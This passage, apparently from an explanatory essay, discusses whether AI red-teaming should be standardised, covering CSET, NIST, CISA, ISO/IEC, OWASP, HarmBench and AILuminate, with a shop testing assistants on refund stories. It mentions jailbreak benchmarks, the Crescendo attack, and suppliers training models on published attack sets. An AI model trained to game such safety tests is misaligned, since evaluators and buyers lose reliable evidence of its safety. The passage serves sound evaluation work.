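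There is plenty of advice that a standard could replace. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, build on earlier work at CSET, in which researchers collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents about AI and reduced them to 258. Crichton and colleagues report that the recommendations often overlap and sometimes conflict, and that many set a goal without explaining how to reach it.

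But they also describe the main objection to a single standard, which is that general guidance often suits particular uses badly. A medical chatbot and the shop's assistant both need tests for false information, but a wrong dose and a wrong return period require different questions and different limits. CSET also points out that AI standards are often designed for large organisations with plenty of resources. A bank might easily meet a rule that every product needs 12 days of expert testing, but the same rule might lead a small shop to give up on testing, or on the assistant.

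The other objection is that tests go out of date. Crichton and colleagues say that recommended practices, especially the detailed ones, keep changing because the technology does. A compulsory set of attacks would also give every supplier a strong reason to train its model on those attacks.

These objections are much stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against an agreed procedure or way to report results. Teams can standardise one of these and leave the others open.

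### Procedures, tests and reports

Most official work concerns the procedure. An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 directed NIST to develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", as Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports. The university held a workshop in February 2024 to support this work. NIST then published voluntary guidance on generative AI, but no standard set of attacks that a product must withstand. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though NIST has continued to work on AI evaluation.

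Some officials doubted that AI needed a separate procedure. Writing for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa argued in *AI Red Teaming* that red teaming should fit into the existing practice of testing and evaluating software. Crichton and colleagues also treat AI models as software systems at their core. This view is clearly right for the shop's payment limit, but ordinary software testing is less helpful for deciding whether a sympathetic reply about a ruined holiday amounts to a promise.

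In 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can obtain a certificate for meeting them, but this shows only that the company has a process for dealing with risks, not that any particular assistant withstood an attack. ISO and IEC also planned a part on red teaming for ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI. OWASP's eight-phase manual from October 2026 is another attempt to standardise red teaming, but no supplier has to follow it.

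Researchers have also tried to standardise the tests. HarmBench, released in February 2024, offered a shared set of harmful requests and a classifier to score the replies, so that people could compare attacks and defences. It became a common reference in research, but sharing the requests was not enough to make results comparable, as the two very different success rates for Crescendo against GPT-4o show.

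MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard and grades a system against reference models. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps others secret, which makes it harder for suppliers to train on the real test. But outsiders can't check whether the secret prompts are harmful, which is a concern because an older published set turned out to include harmless questions about politics. In October 2025, MLCommons added a preliminary jailbreak benchmark that compares a model's safety with and without an attack. A buyer can use such a benchmark to compare underlying models, but no general benchmark will include questions about a particular shop's products, such as its kettles.

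The **report format** seems the easiest thing to standardize. Suppliers could still choose their own attacks, as long as they all reported the details the shop gave for its refund test. Different tests still wouldn't be equivalent, but a buyer could see how many attempts lay behind each success rate. The format would also go out of date slowly, because a new jailbreak doesn't change what "per attempt" means. CSET describes a summer project by Yee to develop such reporting standards, but no format has become the norm.

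The shop doesn't have to wait for one. It can send all three suppliers the same one-page form and ask for access to a test copy of each assistant. Then it can run its own 30 refund stories on each one, with the same number of attempts and the same check of the payment records.
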